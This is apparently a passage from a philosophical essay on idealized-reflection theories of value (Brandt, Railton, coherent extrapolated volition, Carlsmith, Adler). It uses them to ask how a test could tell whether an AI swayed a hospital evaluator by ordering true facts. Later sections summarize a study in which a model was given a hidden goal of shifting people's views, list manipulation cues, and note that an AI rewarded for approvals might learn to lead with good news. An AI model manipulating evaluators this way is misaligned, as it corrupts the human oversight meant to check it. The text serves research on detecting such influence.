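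Brandt also excludes influences that have nothing to do with the facts: anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. In the hospital case, the AI could not call its plan "responsible" or mention that a famous consultant supports it. But none of Brandt's conditions settles whether the rehearsal or the paper records should come first. The procedure has to rely on repetition to remove the effect of order, assuming that by the tenth time through, it hardly matters which fact the evaluator heard first.

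Brandt does not expect everyone to arrive at the same desires. Some desires form so early and firmly that reflection would not remove them, and he counts these as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers would then have a rational desire to keep eating. This is a good reason to doubt Brandt's use of "rational", but the procedure could still have a single result for each person.

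Peter Railton's 1986 version uses an advisor. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how earlier theories led to it. Suppose a labourer's good were whatever a fully informed version of him would want for himself. If that version has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems, he may want to spend his days on a difficult problem, which has little to do with a good life for the labourer. Railton therefore has the informed version consider the actual person's situation and say what he would want that person to want. The advisor is "fully and vividly informed" and makes no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to ends.

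Freedom from error rules out some order effects. An error-free advisor won't reject the hospital plan because the talk about paper records made them forget the rehearsal. But freedom from error doesn't rule out changes of mind that the facts permit but don't require. In Shemmer's example, the informed self goes through a religious conversion of this kind and then wants the actual person to convert too. If reading the same books in another order would not have led to the conversion, two possible advisors, both fully informed and free of error, would give opposite advice.

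Shemmer thinks the account also needs standards for turning the advisor's own goals into advice for someone else. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means promoting a person's well-being, which is what the account is supposed to define. He considers limiting the advice to what the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, perhaps through someone they have reason to trust. This limit would block the advice to convert, but Shemmer argues that the resulting account no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by well-being. The limit would also do little to settle the hospital case, where a reasonable person could accept either approval or rejection.

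### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted a goal for a very powerful AI, not a definition of well-being. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed.

The proposal includes two measures that bear on path dependence. *Spread* is how unpredictable the improved person's wants are. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or too complicated to calculate. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if they weren't. The hospital evaluator's extrapolated wish has spread if they would approve the plan after some ways of growing wiser and reject it after others.

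Yudkowsky says that in such cases the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. So coherent extrapolated volition needs a single output, which can be "undecided", but it doesn't require everyone to have a single endpoint. Allowing "undecided" is a sensible precaution for an AI about to act on behalf of humanity. But if the informed-judgment test returned "undecided" whenever order mattered, it could not assess an AI that had won approval by choosing the order.

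Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, considers a case where an AI's explanation might determine what a person asks for. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, which can happen when each pair draws attention to a different quality. The AI could work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how the AI explained this, it could instead offer the topping they would pick from all three, offer the one they would enjoy most, or let them choose. None of these alternatives depends on the explanation, but they can give different results. A person might pick onions from the three and enjoy mushrooms more, so somebody has to decide which alternative the AI should use.

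The improvements also have to happen in some order. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve, mostly out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the AI works out what Fred would want with less hatred, it finds that he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Suppose it instead began by giving Fred a complete and vivid record of everything Steve had done to him. Fred might decide that his hatred was justified and stop wishing to be rid of it. Yudkowsky avoids part of this problem by having the AI first work out which desires Fred wants it to take into account, and only then what Fred wants overall. This rule makes the procedure more definite, but the result then depends partly on the programmers who wrote it.

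Yudkowsky expects that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion, and he accepts this "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". That may be good enough for choosing a future, but a test of influence requires knowing which of the acceptable endpoints counts as the informed one.

### One fact, two vivid representations

David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), and Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), object that people can vividly represent the same fact in different ways, which can affect their desires differently. The hospital evaluator might see a photograph of a clerk searching through boxes of cards while a worried patient waits, which makes one person's distress vivid, or a chart of how long every patient would wait over the two days, which makes the number of people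 vivid. Both are accurate, and neither uses evaluative language. Telling the evaluator to represent the facts as vividly as possible does not settle how much attention to give each representation.

A defender of Brandt can reply that the evaluator should keep going through both the photograph and the chart until further repetition makes no difference. Whether this works depends on how people combine what they see. Suppose the photograph alone would eventually bring the evaluator's worry to 8 on a ten-point scale, and the chart alone would bring it to 4. Each viewing might move the evaluator's worry halfway towards that item's level, or the evaluator might settle on the average of the levels for all the viewings so far.

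| How viewings combine | Mix | Long-run worry just after the photograph | Long-run worry just after the chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each viewing moves worry halfway to its own level | Alternating | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| All viewings count equally | Alternating | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| All viewings count equally | Two photographs for every chart | 6.7 | 6.7 |

In the top row, repetition soon makes the evaluator's starting point almost irrelevant. After ten viewings, a starting difference of 10 points has shrunk to about 0.01. But the level of worry never settles, because the most recent item always has more influence. If the evaluator averages the items instead, the worry does settle and the order of the viewings stops mattering. The mix of items still matters, so an AI that couldn't gain by showing the photograph first could still gain by supplying twice as many photographs.

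Repetition might also wear a desire down without teaching the person anything. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* considers Brandt's defence that a desire is irrational only so far as repetition "would actually diminish it", not whenever one can imagine it doing so. The book objects that this is no distinction, because "would" still refers to a hypothetical situation. That seems too quick, since it is a fact about a lump of sugar that it would dissolve in hot tea, even if nobody puts it there. But such a claim is only as definite as the situation it describes. If an evaluator would approve after a month of photographs and reject after a month of charts, there is no answer to what they would do after a month of "vivid reflection" until someone specifies how the evidence is presented.

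Loeb also has practical worries, which Gwern summarizes in *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate. Learning enough could take several lifetimes, and a person's judgment might keep changing as they learned more. If the procedure has to stop before the person has learned all the facts, it favors those that came early enough to be included. Limiting the facts to the science of the person's day would give a definite stopping point, but Loeb thinks it would make a person's good depend implausibly on when they lived.

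### Experiences that change later ones

Full-information theories seem to require the evaluator to have experiences as well as learn facts, since a description of a life might leave out what it is like to live it. But an experience, unlike a written fact, may not stay available while the evaluator takes in the others. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in a 1995 article, argue that nobody could have all the necessary experiences and still judge them fairly.

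Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses they might have had, a person would need to know what each would be like. But after several, they could no longer experience one as somebody who had never kissed anyone. Changing the order doesn't help, because only one kiss can come first. Similarly, a clerk who has spent a month with the new database will probably find two days of working on paper more frustrating than a clerk who has only ever used paper.

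Rosati and Sobel also argue, in Shemmer's summary, that comparing experiences fully would require someone to occupy conflicting points of view at once. A devout person and an unbeliever experience the same funeral differently, and nobody can experience it as both. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against Railton's account as it stands.

In the amnesia model, an idealized person lives every possible life, forgetting each one before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. The order of the lives has no effect while the amnesia lasts, because earlier lives can't affect later ones. A LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 sets out this model and Sobel's objections to it. Once the memories return, someone who remembers a thousand lives has to evaluate, say, a quiet life in a village, and recalling that life from their present outlook may be very different from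 having lived it. The experience might also drive them insane. Requiring the idealized person to stay sane might not help, since anyone who could stay sane through this might be too unlike the original person to speak for them.

Some philosophers think a better memory would solve the problem. Gwern reports Beaulieu's argument that someone with enough memory could appreciate the different viewpoints, and Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives in pairs and award points for the results. The points add up to the same total whichever pair the person judges first, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter. The order within a comparison could still matter if the life they had just recalled seemed more vivid. They would then have to judge each pair in both orders and have a rule for cases where the two judgments differ.

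Sobel also worries that an idealized person who had lived far richer lives might conclude that their actual self would be better off dead. We might judge our own life that way after an accident that severely damaged our minds, because we would compare it with what we had lost. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky connects this to the reference points of prospect theory, which also explain the disease problem. Losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Someone used to a life rated 10 out of 10 would see a life rated 6 as a loss of 4, which feels like 8 if losses count double, while someone used to a life rated 2 would see it as a gain of 4.

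Yudkowsky proposes converting judgments about gains and losses into judgments about the outcomes themselves before consulting the idealized self. The life then counts as a 6 wherever the idealized self came from. The idealized self could still predict the actual person's delight at an improvement without sharing it. The conversion would remove the contrast effect, but he says only that it must happen "somehow". Whoever designs it also has to decide how much people's feelings about losses should count.

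### Parallel copies and abstract models

The post also considers replacing the sequence of lives with computer simulations of many versions of the person, which would start from different times and develop along different paths. Some of these versions would vote and make trades in a "parliament", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No version lives more than one life, so none needs amnesia to keep an earlier life from spoiling a later one.

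This solves the sequence problem. But no copy has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the ones it missed. Also, if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing members at random could fill the parliament with mad copies. A reader of the post asks why voting should settle conflicts within one person when people don't accept it as a final answer to conflicts between people.

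Voting can even bring order effects back. Suppose three copies of the hospital evaluator rank three options:

| Copy | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has lived with the new database | Approve | Delay | Reject |
| Has lived through a difficult migration | Delay | Reject | Approve |
| Has lived through two days on paper | Reject | Approve | Delay |

By two votes to one, the copies prefer approval to delay, delay to rejection, and rejection to approval. If they vote on two options and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins. For example, if they begin with approval and delay, approval wins and then loses to rejection. The order of the experiences no longer matters, but whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the verdict. A different method of combining the copies' views could avoid this, but somebody would have to choose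 the method.

Yudkowsky suggests in his comment that nobody needs to live the lives. He accepts that living two of them in turn would introduce "an ordering effect", but doubts that the right judgment is always the one a person would make from the inside. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want an AI to treat that future craving as a reason to give it to him now. The idealized self could instead use an abstract model to predict what each life would be like, then judge those predictions by the person's current values, including how they currently care about their future selves. Anton Tupa similarly argues, in a dissertation Gwern also discusses, that someone could judge a life from facts about it, and he doubts that knowing what an experience is like matters much to evaluating it.

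If an idealized self can consider every prediction together, no experience has to come first, so earlier experiences can't affect later ones. This is the most complete answer to the first-kiss problem, if Sobel is wrong that people must live some lives to judge them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know how something could value conscious experiences without having any. The idealized self would also inherit the hospital evaluator's unsettled values, so even perfect predictions would not determine its judgment.

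Such proposals don't always need a perfect answer. The LessWrong post points out that a theory of what a person's good *is* has to be right in every case, while coherent extrapolated volition only has to estimate it well enough for an AI to act sensibly. Gwern likewise says much of the force of Sobel's argument comes from assuming that the idealized judge must never make a mistake. The informed-judgment test could also tolerate errors if they favored both sides equally. But an AI that can influence the order or the choice of copies can make the errors favor the side it prefers.

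### Why idealize?

David Enoch challenged the whole approach in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Charging a watch's battery can make its reading more accurate because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, charging the battery couldn't make the reading more accurate. Enoch argues that people who think desires make things good likewise have no reason to improve the desires.

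Sobel answered in 2009 that the improvements give people an accurate forecast of the options. Someone who wants to marry their high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the two are incompatible, wants the marriage as they imagine it, and being informed would direct their desire at the marriage as it would actually be. The independent fact to get right is what the marriage would be like, not whether it would be good.

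He compares this with a careful test of ice cream. The testers might clean a person's palate between flavours and vary the order, in case toothpaste spoils whichever comes first. Suppose the person would rate vanilla 7 and chocolate 6, but toothpaste takes 2 points off the first flavour they taste. Chocolate wins 6 to 5 when vanilla comes first, but loses 7 to 4 when it comes first itself. Averaged over both orders, vanilla wins 6 to 5. Because toothpaste isn't part of the ice cream, the testers can correct the order effect without first deciding which flavour the person ought to prefer.

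Sobel's account gives designers a principled reason to remove some kinds of path dependence. If an evaluator rejects the hospital plan because a frightening photograph led them to expect a week on paper, they have misunderstood the plan, and a better forecast would correct that. The account helps much less with the first kiss, because coming first is part of the experience. Sobel mentions this example in a footnote and accepts that full-information accounts would be damaged if there were no intelligible way to provide the forecast, but he leaves the problem for another occasion.

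The forecast also fails when an evaluator fully understands the database and the two days on paper but still favours whichever consideration they met first. Neither order leads to a verdict that rests on a false picture of the plan. The designers could give every evaluator a single endpoint by requiring them to hear the benefits before the risks, but they could just as easily require the reverse. If they tried to choose by asking what the evaluator would prefer after ideal reflection, they would already need to have chosen a procedure for that reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this regress as an objection to idealization in general.

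## No endpoint is privileged

Carlsmith develops this objection in an essay on the limits of idealized values. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after some idealization procedure. On this view, nobody can defend a procedure as accurate, because there is no right answer until somebody has chosen a procedure. The same is true of Enoch's watch, whose reading determined the time.

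Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its software. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the slot still held the same instruction. But they would have little reason to idealize Clippy, since they could already read its values from the slot. He assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and competing wants. The designers of a procedure therefore can't promise to improve the hospital evaluator's knowledge without changing the evaluator's values, because those values are supposed to be whatever the procedure produces.

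We still need a way to exclude brainwashing and blows to the head, which also change a person's values. Carlsmith considers three ways of deciding which procedures count: without reference to the person's attitudes, by their current attitudes, or by the attitudes they would have after idealization. Path dependence causes problems for all three.

### Choosing without consulting the person

Carlsmith finds full information the most compelling candidate for a privileged endpoint. If there are no independent truths about value, someone who knows everything has nothing more to learn from the world and needn't delay a decision to wait for new information.

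But people have to acquire the information in some order. Someone who reads a certain novel or has a certain experience early on may end up with very different values than if it had come last, even if they eventually take in all the same information. Ordinary lives often go this way. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who admires the Stoics and is about to start medical training. As a result, they follow her to Delaware, take up Seneca and make libertarian friends. Carlsmith says only that such contingency may persist under ideal conditions, and he has no proof that it does.

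Knowing what a fully informed person would want, regardless of how they became informed, doesn't settle whether their judgment is right. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to build vast patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and admits that it can't explain the appeal to him. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. The being may see something precious that he can't, or it may have gone badly wrong, and it would count as fully informed in either case. Other fully informed versions of him might want neither mirrors nor puppies.

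The facts also don't determine how to reflect on them. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition about a case. Any rule for this adds a value judgment that doesn't follow from the facts.

### Choosing by the person's present attitudes

The designers could instead ask the evaluator how they would like to reflect. This avoids imposing anyone else's idea of good reflection on them. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about what to conclude. Carlsmith suggests that asking such a person to pick the best procedure is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system.

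His example is Bob, who has to set up a "moral parliament" in which representatives of different outlooks settle his values. The parliament Bob designs might depend on the weather, his breakfast, or the order in which he has read certain books. If someone asks him which of his designs best expresses what he really wants, his answer might depend on the same things. The hospital evaluator could be in this position before hearing anything about the plan. They might ask to hear the risks first if they had just read about a disastrous migration, or the benefits first if they had read about a clinic that kept losing paper files.

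Present attitudes also conflict with one another. Suppose someone wants a colleague to suffer and wishes they didn't want this. A procedure that removes the cruel desire gives priority to the wish not to have it. But both are desires, and it isn't obvious why a desire about another desire should take priority.

If a person's present preferences about reflection are final, those preferences can't be mistaken. Some people might choose a procedure that locks in their beliefs early and leaves them permanently deceived. The natural objection is that they wouldn't choose it if they were better informed.

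### Choosing by idealized attitudes

That protest appeals to an idealized version of the person, and someone has to specify how to idealize them. One way to avoid this circularity is to accept any procedure that a person would endorse after going through it.

Carlsmith thinks this is far too easy to satisfy. If a procedure made an ordinary person care only about paperclips, they would probably be glad of the change, since it led them to pursue paperclips. A less exotic case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but she would call it a revelation afterwards. Her later approval doesn't show which description is right, because the book produced it.

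The same thing could happen at the hospital. An evaluator who hears about the rehearsal first and approves the plan might conclude that people should understand what a plan offers before dwelling on its dangers. If they had heard about the paper records first and rejected the plan, they might have concluded that people should face the worst case before hearing anything that could win them over. Each order leads to both a verdict and a view of how people should reflect that favours that order. An AI that chose the order would also be choosing the standard by which the evaluator later judged that choice.

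Self-approval does exclude some procedures. An evaluator who had looked at photographs of worried patients for a month might say afterwards that the photographs had simply worn them down. But the test excludes only influence that people later regret, and a skilled persuader would try to prevent that regret.

Adding more checks doesn't create a natural stopping point. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten copies have to approve every step. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of copies to check the checkers. He accepts that people have to stop somewhere in practice, but he objects to the idea that some particular stopping point *determines* what is valuable for a person, when a longer process might have exposed a mistake.

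### What is left to choose

Carlsmith allows that all reasonable procedures might converge, and that partial agreement among them could still be useful. If they don't converge, he thinks people have to decide for themselves how far to trust each possible version of themselves. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend can refuse to follow that self. He treats idealized selves as possible advisors, and thinks some choices create a standard instead of conforming to one. He admits he hasn't worked out how such choices avoid being arbitrary.

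A reader of Carlsmith's essay argues that betting on convergence has no downside only for people with few settled values. The case for the bet is that if all good procedures lead to the same place, people lose something by ignoring them, and if they don't, no result is better than any other, so people lose nothing by following one. But someone with firm convictions might give up a cause they would have fought for and get only the arbitrary result of one procedure. The hospital evaluator has little to lose like this, so thinking longer is reasonable for them. If their verdict still depends on the order at the end, though, they will have let the order determine a choice that they could have made themselves.

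If Carlsmith is right, the informed-judgment test has no standard for judging the AI's influence until the evaluator decides how to weigh a better database against two days on paper. By then, the AI may have helped to create that standard.

### From values to beliefs

The same question arises about what people should believe. In effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence, people often speak of "the" expected value of a project, meaning the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. On the usual Bayesian account those probabilities belong to somebody, and Jesse Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, asks whose they are. One answer is that they belong to an ideal agent who has the same evidence as us but reasons far better. Clifton calls the resulting principle Ideal Reflection. If X and Y are the unknown results of two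 projects, E stands for our expectations and E* for the ideal agent's, then:

E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]]

We should expect more from X than from Y exactly when we expect that the ideal agent would. This differs from predicting our own opinion after an experiment, because the ideal agent has only thought better about the evidence we already have.

The principle needs a definite ideal agent, which requires specifying how that agent reflects, including how it chooses its starting probabilities. Clifton cites Carlsmith's argument that probably no reflection process is uniquely privileged. Suppose two agents reflect on the hospital evidence in equally good ways, but one predicts that the new database will save staff 10 hours a week and the other predicts that it will add 5 hours to their work. An evaluator who gives the optimistic estimate a weight of w expects a net saving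 of 10w − 5(1 − w) hours a week, which is positive only if w is more than 1/3. If one of the two agents were the true ideal, w could be the probability that it was the optimistic one, but if neither is, it is unclear what w would be a probability of.

Clifton suggests that this could make our expectations indeterminate and push us towards cluelessness, the view that we can't tell whether an action will do more good than harm overall. A reader objects in a comment on the post that the principle doesn't depend on whether values are objective, since anyone can defer to a better reasoner. That seems right, but it leaves open who the better reasoner is.

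### Where the truth can decide

Beliefs about facts can be checked against outcomes. The database move will either succeed or fail, and researchers can score ways of reflecting by how well they predict such results. Suppose 90 out of 100 similar moves succeeded. Evaluators who heard about the rehearsals first had given every move a 95% chance of success, while those who heard about the dangers first had given every move 70%. The Brier score, a standard measure, counts success as 1 and failure as 0, then averages the squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The evaluators who heard about the rehearsals first score 0.0925, and those who heard about the dangers first score 0.13.

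This is a strong reply to the claim that no endpoint is privileged. Both groups had the same evidence, and neither order is obviously the better way to reflect, but one order led to more accurate forecasts. Where records of forecast accuracy exist, a test of influence can use the procedure that has led to the most accurate forecasts, even if evaluators who follow it are still sensitive to order.

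Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that people could extend this to values by adopting the standards of reasoning that work on questions with right answers. Carlsmith doubts that those standards would carry over. Scientists may have reason to prefer simple theories if the truth in their field tends to be simple, but without an independent truth about value, that gives nobody a reason to prefer simple moral principles. Likewise, the evaluator can use a good forecasting record to judge how likely the move is to fail, but not how much disruption a better database is worth.

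Other questions have true answers that nobody can check yet, such as how a charity's work will affect people a century from now. One endpoint may be closer to the truth than another, but nobody can yet score them against the true answer. Two procedures with identical records on every question people have checked could disagree completely about the rest. A good record of forecasting weekend migrations is some evidence of good judgment about the next century, though probably not much. Values and uncheckable facts are also where an informed-judgment test would be most useful, because people can often check other answers directly.

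### Judging the influence by its process

Perhaps evaluators don't need to know where good reflection would end if they can recognize bad influence when it happens. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) takes this approach, defining rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Manipulation can be wrong as a process even if it leaves the person no worse off. Rational persuasion can still have bad results, since honest advice about diet, for example, might lead someone to develop an eating disorder.

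*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered public policies, investments or health supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. They told the model either to use specific manipulative techniques or to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. The other participants read cards that also argued for one side.

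In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative cues when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet among people who started on the opposite side, about 49% changed sides when the model had these instructions and 46% when it didn't, a difference that was not significant. In finance and health, the instructions did make the model more persuasive on some measures. Still, the results are good evidence that counting manipulative cues does not reliably predict how persuasive the model will be.

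The researchers counted eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an outside group
- casting doubt on other people and institutions
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A model could avoid all of these and still choose which true facts to mention and when. The cards suggest that this choice might matter. They contained six short arguments, all for the same side, and 31% of the people who began on the other side switched after reading them. Some of those people might have switched anyway, and there was no group without arguments to compare them with.

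The earlier framework did include anchoring, framing and cherry-picking. But El-Sayed and colleagues recognize that every conversation structures information somehow, and they count only some ways of doing so as manipulative, such as using biases to distract people from the most relevant information. To apply this at the hospital, an auditor would have to know whether the rehearsal or the paper records were more relevant. But the process standard was meant to avoid the question of how much each should count, which the evaluator hasn't settled.

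Other definitions of manipulation differ. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes influence that bypasses deliberative scrutiny, and gives emotional framing as an example. Anthropic lets Claude appeal to emotions if the appeals are accurate and relevant. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasizes the covert pursuit of an aim that the user has no reason to suspect. By that standard, Gemini was arguably manipulating people even when its instructions told it not to deceive them, because it hid which side it was on. An AI that announced "I want you to approve this plan" would not be hiding its aim, but it could still put the rehearsal first.

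Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, confirm that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. Judgments of individual responses also differ. When Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to label a small sample of difficult responses, the experts' agreement with an AI judge was 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below chance. On clear examples, however, the AI judge was about 95% accurate, so the definitions do work for blatant manipulation.

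### Would it have worked whatever the content?

Carlsmith considers a test that doesn't depend on a list of techniques. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever claim it was used to support, that counts against it. An orator who could convince an audience of anything is a suspicious source of beliefs, and so is a pattern of pixels that could do the same.

He sees problems in both directions. People become attached to their home town and family largely regardless of what these are like, and few would call that brainwashing. The egoist novel may work only because of what it says, so it passes the test, but that doesn't settle whether readers have gained an insight. A similar doubt applies to the multimodal judges described earlier, because the content of the explanations seems to have helped sway them without clearly improving their judgment.

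For order effects, the test's result depends on what counts as content. If the AI had opened with the hospital's parking arrangements instead of the rehearsal, the evaluator would not have approved the plan, so the facts contributed to the approval. But if this evaluator sides with whichever relevant fact comes first, the AI could have obtained either verdict by the same method. The test then counts against the influence of order whichever verdict it favors, and no order would give an untainted verdict.

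### The honest speaker

Even if the AI wants only to inform the evaluator, states both facts accurately, and says it has no preference, it still has to state one of them first. Anthropic's guidance for Claude allows honest speakers to make choices like this. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight creates a clarity they didn't have at the time and that their grief shows how much they cared. A plain account of the missed symptoms would also be true.

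An AI that opens with the rehearsal because it predicts that this will win approval is exploiting a bias, which is wrong by most process standards. Another AI might open with the rehearsal because it happened first, yet use the same words and leave the evaluator with the same verdict. Training can blur this difference in intention, since an AI rewarded for approvals might learn to put good news first without planning to exploit the evaluator. We can therefore use a process standard to fault one AI and clear the other without determining whether the evaluator should have approved.

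Putting both facts on one page doesn't solve the honest AI's problem either, because the evaluator will probably read one before the other. The AI could present them in both orders, which might reveal that the verdict depends on the order but wouldn't show which verdict to keep. It could choose the order by tossing a coin, as experimenters do, and then nobody could accuse it of steering. But if the evaluator is still sensitive to order, the coin toss would determine whether they approve the plan.

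## A range of endpoints can still serve as a standard

A coin toss over how to present the evidence might decide whether the evaluator approves the hospital plan, but the evaluator would reject other plans either way. Suppose the AI proposed shredding the paper records before the move, which would leave staff with nothing to work from if the move failed. The evaluator would say no whether they heard about the rehearsal first or last, and whether it was described in terms of success or failure. If an AI talked them into approving, we could call that a mistake without knowing which order was right.

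Carlsmith allows for something like this. He thinks hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks or make as much helium as possible, so devoting his resources to bricks would be a mistake for him. Similarly, some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair that takes. Carlsmith also points out that people who can't agree on a voting procedure may still all reject one that would be a disaster for everybody. Divergent endpoints might therefore rule out some verdicts even if they can't single one out.

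### Advisors who disagree

Philosophers face the same difficulty in ethics. On an ideal-advisor account, moral facts depend on what a group of rational, well-informed and impartial advisors would prefer. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks what the moral facts would be if the advisors disagreed.

Michael Smith, who holds such an account, argues that fully rational advisors wouldn't disagree, because their desires have a justification that other people could also accept. Adler thinks it is reasonable to deny this. An advisor might favour much higher income taxes because equality fits the values she has always held. Her reasoning is coherent, but it gives an advisor with other values no reason to agree. If advisors can disagree in this way, the account needs a rule for combining their preferences.

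Adler proves that only one rule meets these conditions when there are three or more options:

- If every advisor prefers one option to another, it is better. If every advisor thinks it at least as good, it is at least as good.
- Every advisor counts equally.
- How two options compare depends only on how the advisors rank those two.
- The rule works for any combination of rankings that the advisors might have.

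He calls it the Unanimity Rule. One option is at least as good as another if and only if every advisor thinks so. If one advisor out of a thousand prefers approval and the rest prefer rejection, neither option is better, and the two aren't equally good. Kenneth Arrow showed that a rule that must rank every pair of options can't meet similar conditions without making one person a dictator. Adler's result, which builds on a 1984 proof by John Weymark, avoids this by leaving some pairs unranked.

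We can treat the people at the ends of different acceptable paths as advisors to the hospital evaluator. They would all reject the shredding plan, so it fails under the Unanimity Rule. They disagree about the original plan, so the rule doesn't settle that case.

Majority voting meets the first three of Adler's conditions but can fail the last, because it can produce a cycle, as it did when three copies of the evaluator ranked approval, delay and rejection. Adler notes that voting works if the advisors' rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line, and each advisor has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. Probabilities lie along a line, so someone who ended at 0.70 might think a judgment better the closer it is to 0.70. If everyone ranks judgments by closeness to their own endpoint, a vote among an odd number of endpoints never produces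 a cycle.

Adler expects ideal-advisor theorists to want the same rule for every question. That would lead them back to unanimity if enough questions allow every kind of disagreement. The designers of an informed-judgment test have less reason to insist on one rule, because they want a usable standard, not an account of what goodness is. When the judgment is a single number, they can choose among unanimity, an average and a vote.

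### Five paths and three rules

Suppose there are five acceptable ways to present the two facts about the original hospital plan, and each leads evaluators to a different probability that the plan is worth its risks.

| Path | Endpoint |
| --- | --- |
| Rehearsal first, "95% chance of success" | 0.70 |
| Both facts side by side, with both wordings | 0.62 |
| Rehearsal first, "5% chance of failure" | 0.58 |
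| Paper records first, "95% chance of success" | 0.50 |
| Paper records first, "5% chance of failure" | 0.35 |

The range runs from 0.35 to 0.70, and the average is 0.55. Suppose an AI explains the plan to another evaluator, whose probability changes from 0.50 to 0.62. Relative to any one endpoint, this is an improvement if the new judgment is closer to it than the old one, which is the case when the endpoint is above the midpoint, 0.56. Someone who ended at 0.58 would welcome the change, and someone who ended at 0.50 would not. The same test works for the Brier score if the judgment is a forecast. A person whose own probability is e expects a forecast of x to score (x − e)² + e(1 − e), so they expect the closer forecast to get the lower, and so better, score.

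Unanimity therefore depends on the midpoint between the old and new judgments. A move is an improvement on every path only if the whole range of endpoints lies on the new judgment's side of the midpoint, and a worsening on every path only if the whole range lies on the old judgment's side. If the midpoint falls inside the range, there is no verdict. Averaging instead means comparing the midpoint with 0.55, and voting means counting the endpoints on each side.

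| Move | Midpoint | Unanimity | Average | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.325 | Better | Better | Better, 5–0 |
| 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.725 | Worse | Worse | Worse, 5–0 |
| 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.56 | No verdict | Worse | Better, 3–2 |
| 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.675 | No verdict | Worse | Worse, 4–1 |

The three rules agree when the midpoint of a move is outside the range of endpoints. They give three different answers for the move from 0.50 to 0.62, whose midpoint is 0.56. The move is slightly worse under the average rule because 0.62 is 0.07 from the average endpoint of 0.55, while 0.50 is only 0.05 from it. It is better under the vote rule because three of the five endpoints are above 0.56 and therefore closer to 0.62 than to 0.50.

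The last row may look too lenient, since no acceptable path leads to 0.85. The unanimity requirement doesn't rule out the move from 0.50 to 0.85 because 0.70 is closer to 0.85 than to 0.50. But evaluators on all five paths would think 0.70 a better judgment than 0.85, so the AI should have taken the evaluator no further than 0.70. A test can therefore check where the evaluator ended as well as how they moved, and fault any AI that leaves them outside the range when it could have left them at the nearest edge.

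The midpoint rule also assumes that a step of 0.1 means the same anywhere on the scale. If the designers measured distance in log odds, the midpoint between 0.50 and 0.85 would be about 0.704, just above the range, so the move would count as worse on every path. The other three verdicts of unanimity would stay the same. When a midpoint falls this close to an edge, the verdict is unreliable.

### What would justify an average or a vote?

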